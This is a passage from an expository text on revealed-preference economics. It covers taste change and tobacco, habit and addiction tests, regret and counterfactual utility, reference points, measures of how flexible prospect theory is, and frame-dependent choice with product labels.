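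Varian also points out that the extra variable could be a household's size or location instead of a good. Economists often use these to account for differences in taste. As with context cells, purchases by households of the same size must then be consistent with each other, while purchases by households of different sizes can't conflict. If a quantity is missing, even purchases within a cell don't have to be consistent. Van Bruggen's *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* gives a counterexample to Varian's proof of this result and supplies a new proof.

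The data can fail the test again if we know a limit on spending on the missing good. If the shopper never spends more than 30 a day on cigarettes, the missing price can't explain the choices of soup and salad. Varian suggests calculating the smallest amount of spending on the missing good that would make the record consistent. For a variable such as household size, this would show how important the variable has to be to explain the differences in taste.

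Economists never observe everything people buy, so Varian concludes that the usual tests of maximization also test whether people's choices among the recorded goods are separable from everything else. Separability means that a person's ranking of soup-and-salad bundles, for example, doesn't depend on cigarettes, savings or anything else outside the data.

### Finding the smallest change in taste

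Because their theory can fit any purchases, Adams and colleagues ask how much tastes must have changed. They fix αₜ at zero in a reference period, then find the values for the other periods that have the smallest sum of squares while still fitting the purchases. If the purchases already satisfy GARP, all the values are zero. Otherwise, the method attributes to changing tastes only what prices can't explain.

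The result is a lower bound on the change in taste. Adams (2013), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, an earlier thesis containing much of the same work, warns that the true change may be larger, since larger changes would also fit the purchases. So the method can show that price alone doesn't explain the fall in smoking, but it can't determine what percentage of the fall was due to price or taste.

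The smallest taste change also depends on how we measure change. Squaring the changes penalizes one large jump more than several small steps, so the method favors gradual change. Adams argues that this matches prior beliefs about how smoothly tastes evolve. Gradual change is a reasonable assumption for smoking, but a single frightening news report could change tastes suddenly.

The choice of units matters even more. The computer minimizes αₜ, which is in units of utility, while the virtual price depends on αₜ/λₜ, which is in money. In the soup-and-salad example, adding the two Afriat inequalities shows that the taste for soup must fall by at least λ₁ + λ₂, the sum of the utilities of money on the two days. If we set Monday's value, λ₁, to 1, Tuesday's value can still be any positive number:

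| Utility of money on Tuesday | Smallest fall in taste, in utility | Virtual price of soup on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.1 |

Making the change in utility as small as possible requires an enormous change in the virtual price, and vice versa. With only two purchases, minimizing αₜ pushes the virtual price up without limit. A longer record restricts λₜ more, but the virtual prices from this method still needn't be as close as possible to the market price.

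### Tobacco and education

The data come from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 British households a year. Adams and colleagues use every second year from 1980 to 2000 and follow people who were aged 25 to 35 in 1980. They compare those who left school by the minimum age, then 15, with those who stayed longer.

The survey covered different households each year, so it can't be used to track individual smokers over time. The researchers instead follow percentiles. Within each education group, they rank households by the share of spending that goes to tobacco, and call the 55th percentile light smokers, the 65th moderate smokers and the 75th heavy smokers. This treats the 65th percentile in 1980 and the 65th percentile in 2000 as the same person. It works only if changes in taste never reorder the ranking, as they would if a heavy smoker quit while a moderate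 smoker carried on. The researchers call this assumption "strong but not incredible".

Rising incomes could also hide conflicts between purchases, because budget lines that never cross give a test no power. The researchers therefore estimate what each group would have bought with a specially chosen budget. It starts at the group's median spending in 1980, and after that it is just enough to buy the previous bundle at the new prices. Along these budgets, the estimated share of spending on tobacco changed as follows:

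| | Less educated, 1980 | Less educated, 2000 | More educated, 1980 | More educated, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The analysis has only two goods, tobacco and everything else that households use up quickly, such as food and fuel. With two goods, the theory fits even if a group buys the same amount of tobacco twice, because the one remaining good can't produce a cycle by itself. The study is therefore a measurement that assumes the theory is true.

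The rise in price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups, so explaining it required some change in taste in every group. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated moved further away from tobacco, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two education groups didn't overlap. The intervals did overlap among heavy smokers, and in several years the money value of the taste change for less educated heavy smokers was not significantly different from zero.

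Adams and colleagues then repeated the analysis for moderate and heavy smokers, separating light drinkers from heavy drinkers. The tastes of less educated groups still typically changed less, but the difference was statistically significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Among heavy smokers who drank heavily, tastes hardly changed at either level of education. They conclude that the differences were significant for every group except this last one, which is more than these results support.

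The researchers required all six groups to share one base utility function, because otherwise their values of αₜ would not be comparable. As a result, any lasting difference between the groups also counts as a difference in taste for tobacco, whether it comes from health beliefs, family life or work.

Income may also explain the differences between education groups. Adams distinguishes "raw" tastes, measured by αₜ, from "effective" tastes, which are what people would pay. If an extra pound matters less to richer people, they would pay more to avoid smoking than poorer people who dislike it just as much. In the thesis, the differences between education groups were significant for effective tastes but not for raw ones. They became significant for raw tastes only after Adams added a life-cycle theory, which restricts how the utility of money can change over time. Without that restriction, it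 remains possible that less educated people would smoke less if they had more money.

Two surveys provide some outside evidence that tastes changed. In 1984, 45 percent of more educated people and 40 percent of less educated people believed that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996, the figures were 83 and 72 percent. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 26 percent for 1984, which can't be right if both groups were well above it.) Adams and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and leave a formal test to later work.

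The theory could become refutable if we assume that people don't forget what they have learned about smoking, so their taste for tobacco never rises. In the soup-and-salad example, the shopper's taste for soup has to be lower on Tuesday than on Monday to explain the purchases. A health warning about soup between the two days could account for the drop. But if the shopper had made the same purchases in the opposite order, the taste for soup would have had to rise after the warning, and the explanation would fail.

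### Keeping tastes fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should not explain behavior by changes in taste at all. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and looking for changes in prices and incomes instead. For example, they argued that someone who listens to more and more music wanted musical enjoyment all along, and that past listening has built up a kind of capital that makes each further hour more enjoyable. The same enjoyment now takes less time and money, so the person seeks more of it. With a harmful addiction, past use can instead reduce the enjoyment from each dose.

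The price of enjoyment is also one that nobody pays or records. An economist who may choose the amount of accumulated capital freely in each period can fit any purchases, just as with αₜ. Calling the variable capital instead of taste adds nothing testable by itself. A rule that calculates capital from past purchases helps, because the economist can then no longer set it separately for each period.

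### Habits that can fail a test

Ian Crawford, one of the researchers on the tobacco study, had already tested a theory with such a rule. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford 2009, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2010) modifies the life-cycle theory, in which households also know future prices and interest rates, by letting last quarter's tobacco purchases affect this quarter's utility.

This theory has hidden prices too, but they have to add up. When a household buys tobacco, it takes into account the enjoyment now and the effect next quarter, so

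price now = value now + value next quarter,

with all amounts discounted to the same date. If a pack costs 5 and smoking it is worth 8 today, the habit it leaves behind must cost the smoker 3 next quarter. That cost of 3 must then also be consistent with what the household buys next quarter. In the British study, nothing connects one period's αₜ to the next. For any given discount rate, a computer can check by linear programming whether suitable hidden values exist, so Crawford repeats the check for a range of discount rates.

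Crawford applied the test separately to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each observed for up to eight quarters. The pass rates below for random shoppers are one minus the power Crawford reports.

| Theory | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Life cycle without habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
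| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits for all 14 goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Three quarters of the households failed the test with a one-quarter tobacco habit, so the theory rules out a lot of behavior. But random shoppers passed just as often as real ones, so its improvement over the life-cycle theory is no evidence for habits. A two-quarter habit does better, even though it rules out much less behavior. When Crawford combined two-quarter habits for tobacco with one-quarter habits for everything else, all but three households passed.

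Unobserved interest rates could also explain many of the failures. Crawford used a published average rate, although households borrow on different terms. About half of the households that failed the test with a one-quarter habit would pass if the interest rate were changed by half a percentage point or less. An adjustment that small is plausible, but the data don't include the rates households actually paid.

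Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, tested a theory closer to the accumulated capital of Stigler and Becker. It is the addiction-stock theory that Demuynck later compared with three others, and it comes from a 1988 article by Becker and Kevin Murphy. The stock changes from quarter to quarter as follows:

next quarter's stock = (1 − δ) × this quarter's stock + this quarter's purchases.

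The depreciation rate δ is the fraction of the stock that wears off each quarter. If δ is 1, only the previous quarter matters and the theory reduces to a one-quarter habit. With a lower δ, smoking has a longer effect, but the analyst can't choose a separate effect for each past quarter, as they can with a two-quarter habit.

The addiction stock did best of the four theories in that comparison. The share of real households it fitted was 15 percentage points higher than the share of random shoppers. Demuynck and Verriest also tested a two-quarter habit on the same 671 households. It fitted 94 percent of them but about 96 percent of random shoppers, so the advantage found in Crawford's larger sample disappeared. Among 137 households that bought both tobacco and alcohol in every quarter, using separate stocks for the two goods fitted real households more often than random shoppers, by about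 17 points.

The stock's starting value is still unknown, because the survey doesn't show how much people smoked before it began. Demuynck and Verriest estimate it from the change in purchases between the first two quarters and also try nearby values. Combining these starting values with the possible depreciation and discount rates gives each household up to 72 chances to pass.

Adding another hidden variable made the theory fit more households but predict less well. When Demuynck and Verriest allowed for limits on borrowing, which the survey doesn't record, the pass rate for the model with an addiction stock rose to 87 percent for real households and 79 percent for random shoppers, so the gap between them fell from 15 points to 8. Some families surely do face such limits, but bank statements would be better evidence of this than failed consistency tests.

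Passing a habit test doesn't establish that past consumption caused the purchases. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares habits with anticipation, in which expected future consumption affects utility now. It shows that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish the two theories unless the analyst assumes more about the form of utility.

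Habit is another possible explanation for the British results. Suppose a tax rise makes someone smoke less this year, and the weaker habit makes smoking less attractive next year. The tax caused both reductions, but a method that allows only for current prices and changing tastes may count the later one as a change in taste. Adams and colleagues used data from every second year partly for this reason, citing evidence that habits weaken within that time. If some smokers' habits last longer, part of the measured change in taste is a delayed response to price, and the study understates the effect of taxes.

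## Choices between gambles: reference points, regret and flexible formulas

People who choose between gambles may care about what might have happened as well as what did. This gives economists another context variable that they can't observe directly. The French economist Maurice Allais made the problem famous in 1953 with two choices between gambles:

| | Gamble | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
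|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | – | 100% | – |
| | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | C | – | 11% | 89% |
| | D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. In expected utility theory, a person gives each prize a utility u and picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Choosing A over B then means that

0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0),

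after subtracting the 89 percent chance of a million that both gambles share. Choosing D over C means exactly the opposite, after subtracting an 89 percent chance of nothing. No utilities can satisfy both inequalities. The pattern violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of the two a person prefers.

Redescribing the outcomes removes the violation. Someone who picks B and wins nothing has given up a sure million, while someone who picks D and wins nothing probably would have won nothing anyway. Suppose the utility of a million is 10, of five million 12, of winning nothing 0, and of winning nothing after turning down a sure million −20. Then the expected utility is 10 for A and 9.9 for B, and 1.1 for C and 1.2 for D, so the usual choices, A and D, maximize expected utility.

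If the extra outcome can have any utility, it can explain all four possible patterns of choice. But choosing B and C would require winning nothing to be more pleasant after turning down a sure million than it would be otherwise. An economist who rules that out in advance, perhaps by using Broome's justifiers, can still exclude this pattern.

### Regret theory

In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed regret theory, which replaces the special outcome with a formula for every comparison. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* uses Bell's version:

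utility = y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)).

Here y is what the person receives, z is what the other gamble would have paid, and λ is a positive number that controls the strength of regret. If y is less than z, the person feels regret, and doubling the shortfall more than doubles the regret.

The paper applies the formula to a smaller version of Allais's choices by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. But most also prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, although both probabilities are simply a quarter of what they were. If separate draws decide the gambles and λ is 0.003, the formula gives these values:

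| | Gamble on $3,000 | Gamble on $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,985 | 1,580 |
| Second choice | −23,664 | −820 |

The formula fits both choices only if regret is extreme. Any λ that fits them makes missing out on $4,000 hurt as much as losing more than $10,000. A formula in which each extra dollar mattered less than the one before could fit both choices with milder regret.

Unlike the special outcome, the formula predicts how people will choose in new situations. Suppose a single draw from 100 tickets decides both gambles in the second choice. The $4,000 gamble pays on tickets 1 to 20 and the $3,000 gamble on tickets 1 to 25. Each gamble has the same chances as before, so expected utility theory predicts no change. But on 75 tickets both gambles pay nothing, so there is nothing to regret. On the other 25, the $3,000 gamble always pays and the $4,000 gamble pays 80 percent of the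 time, exactly as in the first choice. So according to the formula, anyone who took the sure $3,000 should now prefer the $3,000 gamble, and the reversal should disappear.

Regret theory also predicts cycles in a particular direction. Suppose one roll of a die decides three gambles:

| Roll | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 or 4 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
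| 5 or 6 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Someone who chooses X over Y risks two small regrets of $1,000 to avoid one large regret of $2,000. Large regrets count disproportionately, so X is better than Y. For the same reason, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X. Bell's formula allows only this cycle, whatever the value of λ, while the recipe that splits every option by its alternative could fit all eight possible patterns of choice among three gambles.

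Starmer and Sugden tested predictions of this kind in 1993 and found that much of the apparent effect of regret came from how they displayed the gambles. People gave a prize more weight when the display split its probability between two separate events.

### Axioms for counterfactual utility

A regretful person's choices can form a cycle, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that the underlying preferences can still be consistent. The paper considers complete situations, which specify the person's decision and what every available decision would have led to. A counterfactual utility assigns a number to each complete situation. The paper proves that preferences over probability distributions of these situations can be represented as maximizing expected counterfactual utility exactly when they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory: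 completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

The usual choices violate independence when we describe the gambles only by their prizes. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, each gamble in the second choice gives a 25 percent chance of playing its counterpart from the first and otherwise pays nothing. Both gambles share that 75 percent chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both choices. In a complete situation, however, "I took the $3,000 gamble and won nothing" differs from "I took the $4,000 gamble and won nothing," so the gambles no longer have a part in common and independence doesn't apply.

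On their own, the axioms rule out very little observable behavior. When separate draws decide the gambles, the second choice includes a situation that never occurs in the first, in which the $4,000 gamble pays and the $3,000 gamble doesn't. A theorist can assign that situation whatever utility produces the observed choice. The single draw from 100 tickets removes this freedom, because the only new situation is that both gambles pay nothing. If people don't care which gamble they took when neither pays, no counterfactual utility can explain a reversal under the single draw.

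The axioms also require people to compare taking an option in one choice with taking an option in the other, such as the sure $3,000 in the first with the $4,000 gamble in the second. Without such comparisons, many combinations of utilities and beliefs explain the same decisions. Experimental subjects never face these comparisons, which resemble Maurice's preferences between outings that nobody could offer him. According to the paper, some people do face them, such as an official who can afford a program in only one of two cities.

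Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a utility sensible either. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil used a game of Russian roulette to object to counterfactual utility. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose a player who survives scores only if the other gun would have killed, getting one point with the deadlier gun and half a point with the safer one. If the guns fire independently, the player averages 5/42 of a point with the deadlier gun and 3/42 with the safer one, and so picks the deadlier gun.

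The paper responds with the example of a judge who can release someone before trial or impose cash bail. The probability of another arrest is 1/6 after release and 1/7 after bail. If the judge cares twice as much about avoiding an arrest that bail would cause as about preventing one through bail, the judge has the same utility function as the roulette player. Many people would find the judge's preferences reasonable. The axioms allow both sets of preferences, so deciding which is sensible requires some other argument.

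Two further axioms add restrictions:

- If people are indifferent to what the rejected options would have led to, counterfactual utility reduces to ordinary utility, and it can no longer explain the reversal by regret.
- If they care about those outcomes but not about which ones occur together, utility is a sum with one term for each option. With only two options, such a sum always ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility.

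The second restriction is useful in medicine, where each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody sees what the other treatment would have done. Experimenters who study gambles don't need it, because they decide which outcomes occur together.

### Reference points that nobody observes

People may also compare what they get with what they expected. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people dislike a loss from a reference point more than they like an equal gain. To keep economists from choosing reference points freely, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person expected and that people correctly predict their own choices. A choice is a "personal equilibrium" if someone who expects to make it will not want to switch.

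Suppose tea is worth 10 to someone, coffee 9 and juice 8. Getting an unexpected drink also counts as a gain equal to its value, and missing the expected drink counts as a loss of twice its value. If the person expects coffee, coffee is worth 9, but switching to tea is worth only 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. If they expect juice, juice is worth 8 and switching to tea is worth 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. On any menu, the person does best by choosing the drink they expect, so all three drinks are personal equilibria. An observer who doesn't know what the person expected can therefore explain any choices by assuming the person expected each drink they picked.

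The theory rules out more behavior if the observer knows every option that the person would ever settle on from each menu. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in a 2006 working paper that, for choices without risk, personal equilibrium then amounts to maximizing a ranking that compares every pair of options but needn't be transitive. This ranking places x at least as high as y if someone who expects x would not switch to y. An option is a personal equilibrium exactly when it ranks at least as high as every other option on the menu.

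The ranking can be intransitive. If juice is worth 6.5 instead of 8, someone who expects juice would not switch to coffee but would switch to tea. Given a choice between coffee and juice, or between coffee and tea, this person could settle on either drink, but they would always choose tea over juice. Such choices must still satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Kőszegi and Rabin also suggested that people choose the best of their personal equilibria. With values of 10, 9 and 8, this person would then choose tea whenever it was available. Choosing coffee even once from a menu that included tea would contradict the theory, at least for those values.

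Experimenters can also set people's expectations themselves. In 2011, Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk, Lorenz Goette and David Huffman paid people to count zeros in tables for as long as they liked. Participants knew in advance that they had an even chance of receiving their earnings or a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for one group and 7 for the other. The fixed payment didn't change what another table was worth, so it shouldn't have mattered to someone without a reference point. But the group with the higher fixed payment worked longer, and many people stopped when their earnings exactly matched the fixed payment.

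When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments for a 2016 study, this experiment was one of those in which they found no statistically significant effect. In 2017 Uri Gneezy and colleagues varied the payments and probabilities more widely, and effort changed in ways that the theory doesn't predict. These results count against the theory because the experimenters had fixed the expectations in advance, so nobody could choose new reference points afterwards to fit the results.

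### Measuring the flexibility of a formula

Formulas with free parameters rarely fit data exactly, so counting the records they fit, as Selten's index does, can be misleading. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang illustrate this in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* with two outcomes, each between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second outcome to be higher than the first. Another divides the possible pairs into a fine checkerboard and allows every other square. Each theory fits half of the possible pairs exactly, but every pair is close to one that the checkerboard allows, so the checkerboard rules out almost nothing of interest.

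They therefore measure how closely a theory can fit. They generate random data, find the parameters that bring the theory closest to each set, and calculate

restrictiveness = (theory's average error on random data) / (baseline's average error on random data).

The baseline is a simple prediction that any serious theory should improve on. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random data no better than the baseline does. The first theory above scores about 0.30 and the checkerboard scores 0.02.

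A restrictive theory may also be wrong, so they measure its fit to real data separately:

completeness = (baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − lowest achievable error).

Even the best possible prediction has some error, because different people respond differently to the same gamble. A completeness of 1 means that no other prediction based on the same information would do better. When both measures use squared errors, completeness is the share of the avoidable error that the theory removes on real data, and one minus restrictiveness is the share it removes on random data. We can therefore compare these two shares directly.

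Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measures to an experiment by Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper. In Zurich, 179 people stated their certainty equivalent for each of 25 gambles, the sure amount they valued as much as the gamble. For a 95 percent chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing, the average answer was 15.16 francs, although the gamble pays 19 on average.

Prospect theory predicts these answers with three parameters. A gamble that pays a higher prize h with probability p, and a lower prize l otherwise, has the value

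w(p) hᵅ + (1 − w(p)) lᵅ, where w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same value as the gamble. The parameter α controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal, while γ and δ control how people distort probabilities. γ changes the shape of the distortion, and δ raises or lowers the weight on the higher prize. Bruhin and colleagues also ran the experiment on another Zurich sample and found that most people in it had values near α = 0.90, γ = 0.43 and δ = 0.86. With those values, the formula predicts a certainty equivalent of 14.6 francs for the gamble above.

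Fudenberg and colleagues compared prospect theory with Gul's theory of disappointment aversion. Gul's theory uses the same function for money but has only one parameter for probabilities. For people who dislike disappointment, this parameter lowers the weight on the higher prize. In the random data, every certainty equivalent had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a better gamble had to have a higher certainty equivalent. The baseline prediction was the gamble's average payout.

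| Theory | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Error removed on random data | Error removed on real data (completeness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 72% | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 53% | 27% |

Prospect theory removes 95 percent of the error in predicting these answers, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the theory would have fitted most data well. It still fits real people's answers much better than random data, leaving 5 percent of the error instead of 28 percent. Disappointment aversion fits real people's answers worse than random data, so it rules out choices people actually make.

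Adding γ to any version of prospect theory greatly improves its fit to real data and makes it only slightly more flexible, whereas adding δ makes the theory much more flexible but hardly improves the fit. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to flexibility, just as the number of preference orders was for choices from menus. In a test on simple games, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory with a single parameter had a completeness of 0.73 and a restrictiveness of 0.97, so it fitted real play well but barely fitted random play.

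Flexibility also depends on how many possible prizes a gamble has. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for gambles with three prizes and 0.83 for gambles with six. The same three parameters then have to account for more prizes and probabilities at once. Experimenters can therefore test the theory harder by using gambles with more prizes.

The scores also depend on what counts as random behavior. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend the method to a continuous range of gambles and generate smoother random data. With 100 gambles to learn from, prospect theory's restrictiveness is only 0.123. Fixing δ at 1 raises it to 0.584, while completeness on the real data stays nearly the same. This two-parameter version is much better supported because it fits the real data almost as well and could have failed in many more ways.

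This extension can also measure methods whose formulas nobody can write down in advance. The researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write programs that predict certainty equivalents. In one setup it wrote the program without running any code, and in the other it could test its code for up to 20 rounds. The programs had nearly the same completeness on the real data, 0.988 and 0.989, but their restrictiveness was 0.328 without testing and 0.025 with it.

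The difference came from the formulas the model used. On random data, it used a formula from the same family as prospect theory 92 percent of the time without testing, but only 10 percent with testing. On the real data, it used such a formula every time in both setups, so a good fit to those data could not show that the setup with testing would have fitted almost anything. The real data are also public, so the model may have been trained on them.

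### Choosing the parameters in advance

Restrictiveness measures what a formula can do with its best-fitting parameters. But economists who use prospect theory usually have some idea of the parameters before they see new data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) treats these expectations as part of the theory. Einsiedler draws the parameters at random from a distribution based on earlier estimates, rather than fitting them to the Zurich answers, and averages the errors over many draws.

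| Theory | Completeness, fitted | Completeness, drawn from earlier estimates | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

The baseline here is the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes, which is easier to beat than the average payout, so these figures are not comparable with those of Fudenberg and colleagues. Two thirds of prospect theory's success doesn't depend on fitting it to these people, whereas nearly all of disappointment aversion's success depends on it. Expected utility keeps the largest share of its success without fitting, partly because fitting adds little to a prediction of the average payout, which has no parameters and already has a completeness of 0.493.

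The averaging penalizes a theory for being vague as well as wrong. If the parameters of prospect theory are drawn uniformly from their permitted range, its completeness is −0.495, so a typical draw does worse than the midpoint. But the average of the predictions from all the draws has a completeness of 0.811, so the predictions center on roughly the right answers even though most of them are far off.

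Prospect theory is more flexible than disappointment aversion or expected utility when the parameters can take any value, but not when they are set in advance. Einsiedler scores restrictiveness in two parts. The first is how much the formula excludes with any parameters, which gives 0.14 for prospect theory, 0.28 for disappointment aversion and 0.34 for expected utility. The second is how narrowly the earlier estimates concentrate the theory's predictions within what the formula allows. With both parts combined, prospect theory and disappointment aversion each score 0.956 and expected utility scores 0.877.

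The prospect theory formula can fit many kinds of behavior, but most of them require parameters that earlier studies make unlikely. A researcher who commits to the estimates from those studies can therefore be wrong about new data in ways that a researcher who fits the parameters afterwards can't. Under this constraint, prospect theory's better fit no longer comes from greater flexibility. Prospect theory ranks above expected utility unless the formula counts at least five times as much as the parameters. Some of the earlier estimates come from the Zurich experiment itself, but these are a small part of the 812 estimates collected from 166 papers.

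Committing to earlier estimates worked badly for losses. The same 179 people also valued 25 gambles in which they could only lose money. Fitted to these answers, prospect theory had a completeness of 0.980. With parameters drawn from earlier estimates for losses, completeness fell to −0.293 for prospect theory, −0.508 for expected utility and −2.043 for disappointment aversion, so all three did worse than the midpoint. The best value of α for these gambles was about 1.4, and earlier estimates gave only about a 2 percent chance of a value above that. Einsiedler attributes this mainly to the two largest gambles, because people became more cautious as the stakes rose and a power function can't represent that.

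The context variable here has two values, gains and losses. A version of prospect theory fitted with the same parameters for both has an average completeness of 0.827, and separate parameters raise it to 0.976. Anyone can tell which context a gamble belongs to, and each context contains 25 gambles, so the theory could still fail in many ways after this split.

A person's type is harder to observe. Einsiedler also scores how well each theory predicts the spread of answers among different people. Bruhin and colleagues had sorted participants in two other samples into types. Most of these participants distorted probabilities, and some hardly did. Prospect theory with these published types has a completeness of 0.696 on this measure. Spreading people evenly over all permitted parameters gives 0.700, so knowing the published types didn't improve the predictions. When people are spread evenly over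 the parameters of expected utility or disappointment aversion, both theories do worse than the baseline. Much of prospect theory's success in describing how people differ therefore comes from the range of answers its formula can produce, even without specifying which types exist.

### Testing without a formula

The results so far concern particular formulas, so expected utility may have fit badly only because its formula had one parameter, α. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, use tests that allow any increasing utility function for money. Their subjects divide a budget among three assets, each paying out in a different state of the world. The researchers calculate versions of Afriat's efficiency index for increasingly strict theories. The loosest requires only that choices fit some increasing utility function over bundles of assets. A stricter one also requires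 people to prefer gambles that offer better chances of higher payoffs, and the strictest requires expected utility.

When subjects know that all three states are equally likely, most of them score only slightly lower on expected utility than on the requirement to prefer better gambles. Theories that share this requirement, including the version of prospect theory above, can therefore fit most subjects only slightly better than expected utility does. The improvement can be larger when subjects know the probability of only one state. In that experiment, 29 percent of the 154 subjects score above 0.9 on expected utility, while 68 percent do so on a looser theory that lets people dislike unknown probabilities.

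The result for known probabilities seems to conflict with prospect theory's large advantage in the Zurich data, but the experiments differ in two important ways. Dembo and colleagues let expected utility use any increasing function for money, while the Zurich studies restricted it to a power function. Their three states also had equal probabilities, whereas the Zurich gambles had probabilities from 5 to 95 percent, a range that makes the distortion described by γ easier to detect.

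## Product labels and default options: preference or mistake?

Economists have to infer a person's reference point or control it in an experiment, but they can observe other context variables directly. Anyone browsing an online shop can see which products have a "best-seller" label, and any employer knows its pension plan's default, which is what employees get if they do nothing.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, call such a feature a frame, meaning observable information that affects what people choose but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a vacation catalog.

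### When every frame has its own ranking

Standard theory assigns a choice to each menu A, while Salant and Rubinstein assign one to each pair (A, f), where f is the frame. In one of their examples, a shopper gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and picks the product with the highest result. Suppose the weights are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice. With one advertisement each, the shopper picks tea. If juice has four, the shopper picks juice. An observer who counts the advertisements can learn about the weights and predict later choices. Neither is possible from the menus and choices alone, because the shopper picks every drink on every menu at one time or another.

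If nobody records the frames, the theory fits any behavior. Salant and Rubinstein prove this for records that list everything a person sometimes picks from each menu. They create one frame for every option. In the frame for tea, the person picks tea from every menu where it is listed as a pick, and some other listed pick from the remaining menus. Together, the frames reproduce the whole record. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) similarly argues that, with suitable frames and utility functions, general models of framing can easily explain all seven regularities it lists from experiments on wording.

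Recording the frames alone doesn't make the theory testable. Suppose a shop always sells the same two televisions and changes only which of them have labels. Each arrangement of labels is then a context cell with a single menu, so a separate ranking for each arrangement can fit any purchases. If the shop also changed which televisions it sold, an economist could check whether purchases under the same labels satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But many shops rarely change their range, so a useful test has to relate choices under one arrangement of labels to choices under another.

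### A label that can only help

Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, assume that a label never lowers a product's value. A product x is worth u(x) without a label and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative. Its value doesn't depend on which other products have labels. The shopper buys whichever product is worth most.

With two products, A and B, there are four arrangements of labels and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for choosing. If utility could depend on the labels in any way, all 16 would fit. Cheung and Masatlioglu's theory allows only six, the three below and the same three with A and B exchanged.

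| Rule | No labels | Only A has one | Only B has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | A | A |
| A, unless only B has a label | A | A | B | A |
| A, unless B has a label | A | A | B | B |

Under one of the ten excluded rules, the shopper buys A when only B has a label and buys B when neither does. The theory excludes this rule because taking the label off B can't make B more attractive. In general, removing a label from a product the shopper didn't buy must not change the choice. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that a record fits the theory exactly when it meets this condition, provided the record includes every arrangement with up to three labels.

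The theory excludes a far larger share of possible rules as the number of products grows. With three products it allows 33 of 6,561 rules, or 0.5 percent, and with four it allows 196 of about 4.3 billion. So a shopper who bought at random would fit the theory 37.5 percent of the time with two products, but almost never with four.

Sales figures can also refute the theory, even if buyers differ in their tastes and in how they respond to labels. Suppose 70 percent of buyers choose product A when no product has a label, 45 percent when either of its two rivals alone has one, and 10 percent when both rivals do. These figures refute the theory, although each label draws buyers away from A, as the theory predicts.

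A label on B can't bring A any new buyers, so A's fall from 70 to 45 percent means the label draws away 25 percent of all buyers. The label on C also draws away 25 percent. When both rivals have labels, a buyer leaves A only if one of the labeled rivals is worth more to them than A, and that rival's label alone would have made them leave. So at most 25 + 25 = 50 percent of all buyers can leave, and at least 20 percent should still buy A. Only 10 percent do, so the theory is false for these buyers, however many other products the shop sells.

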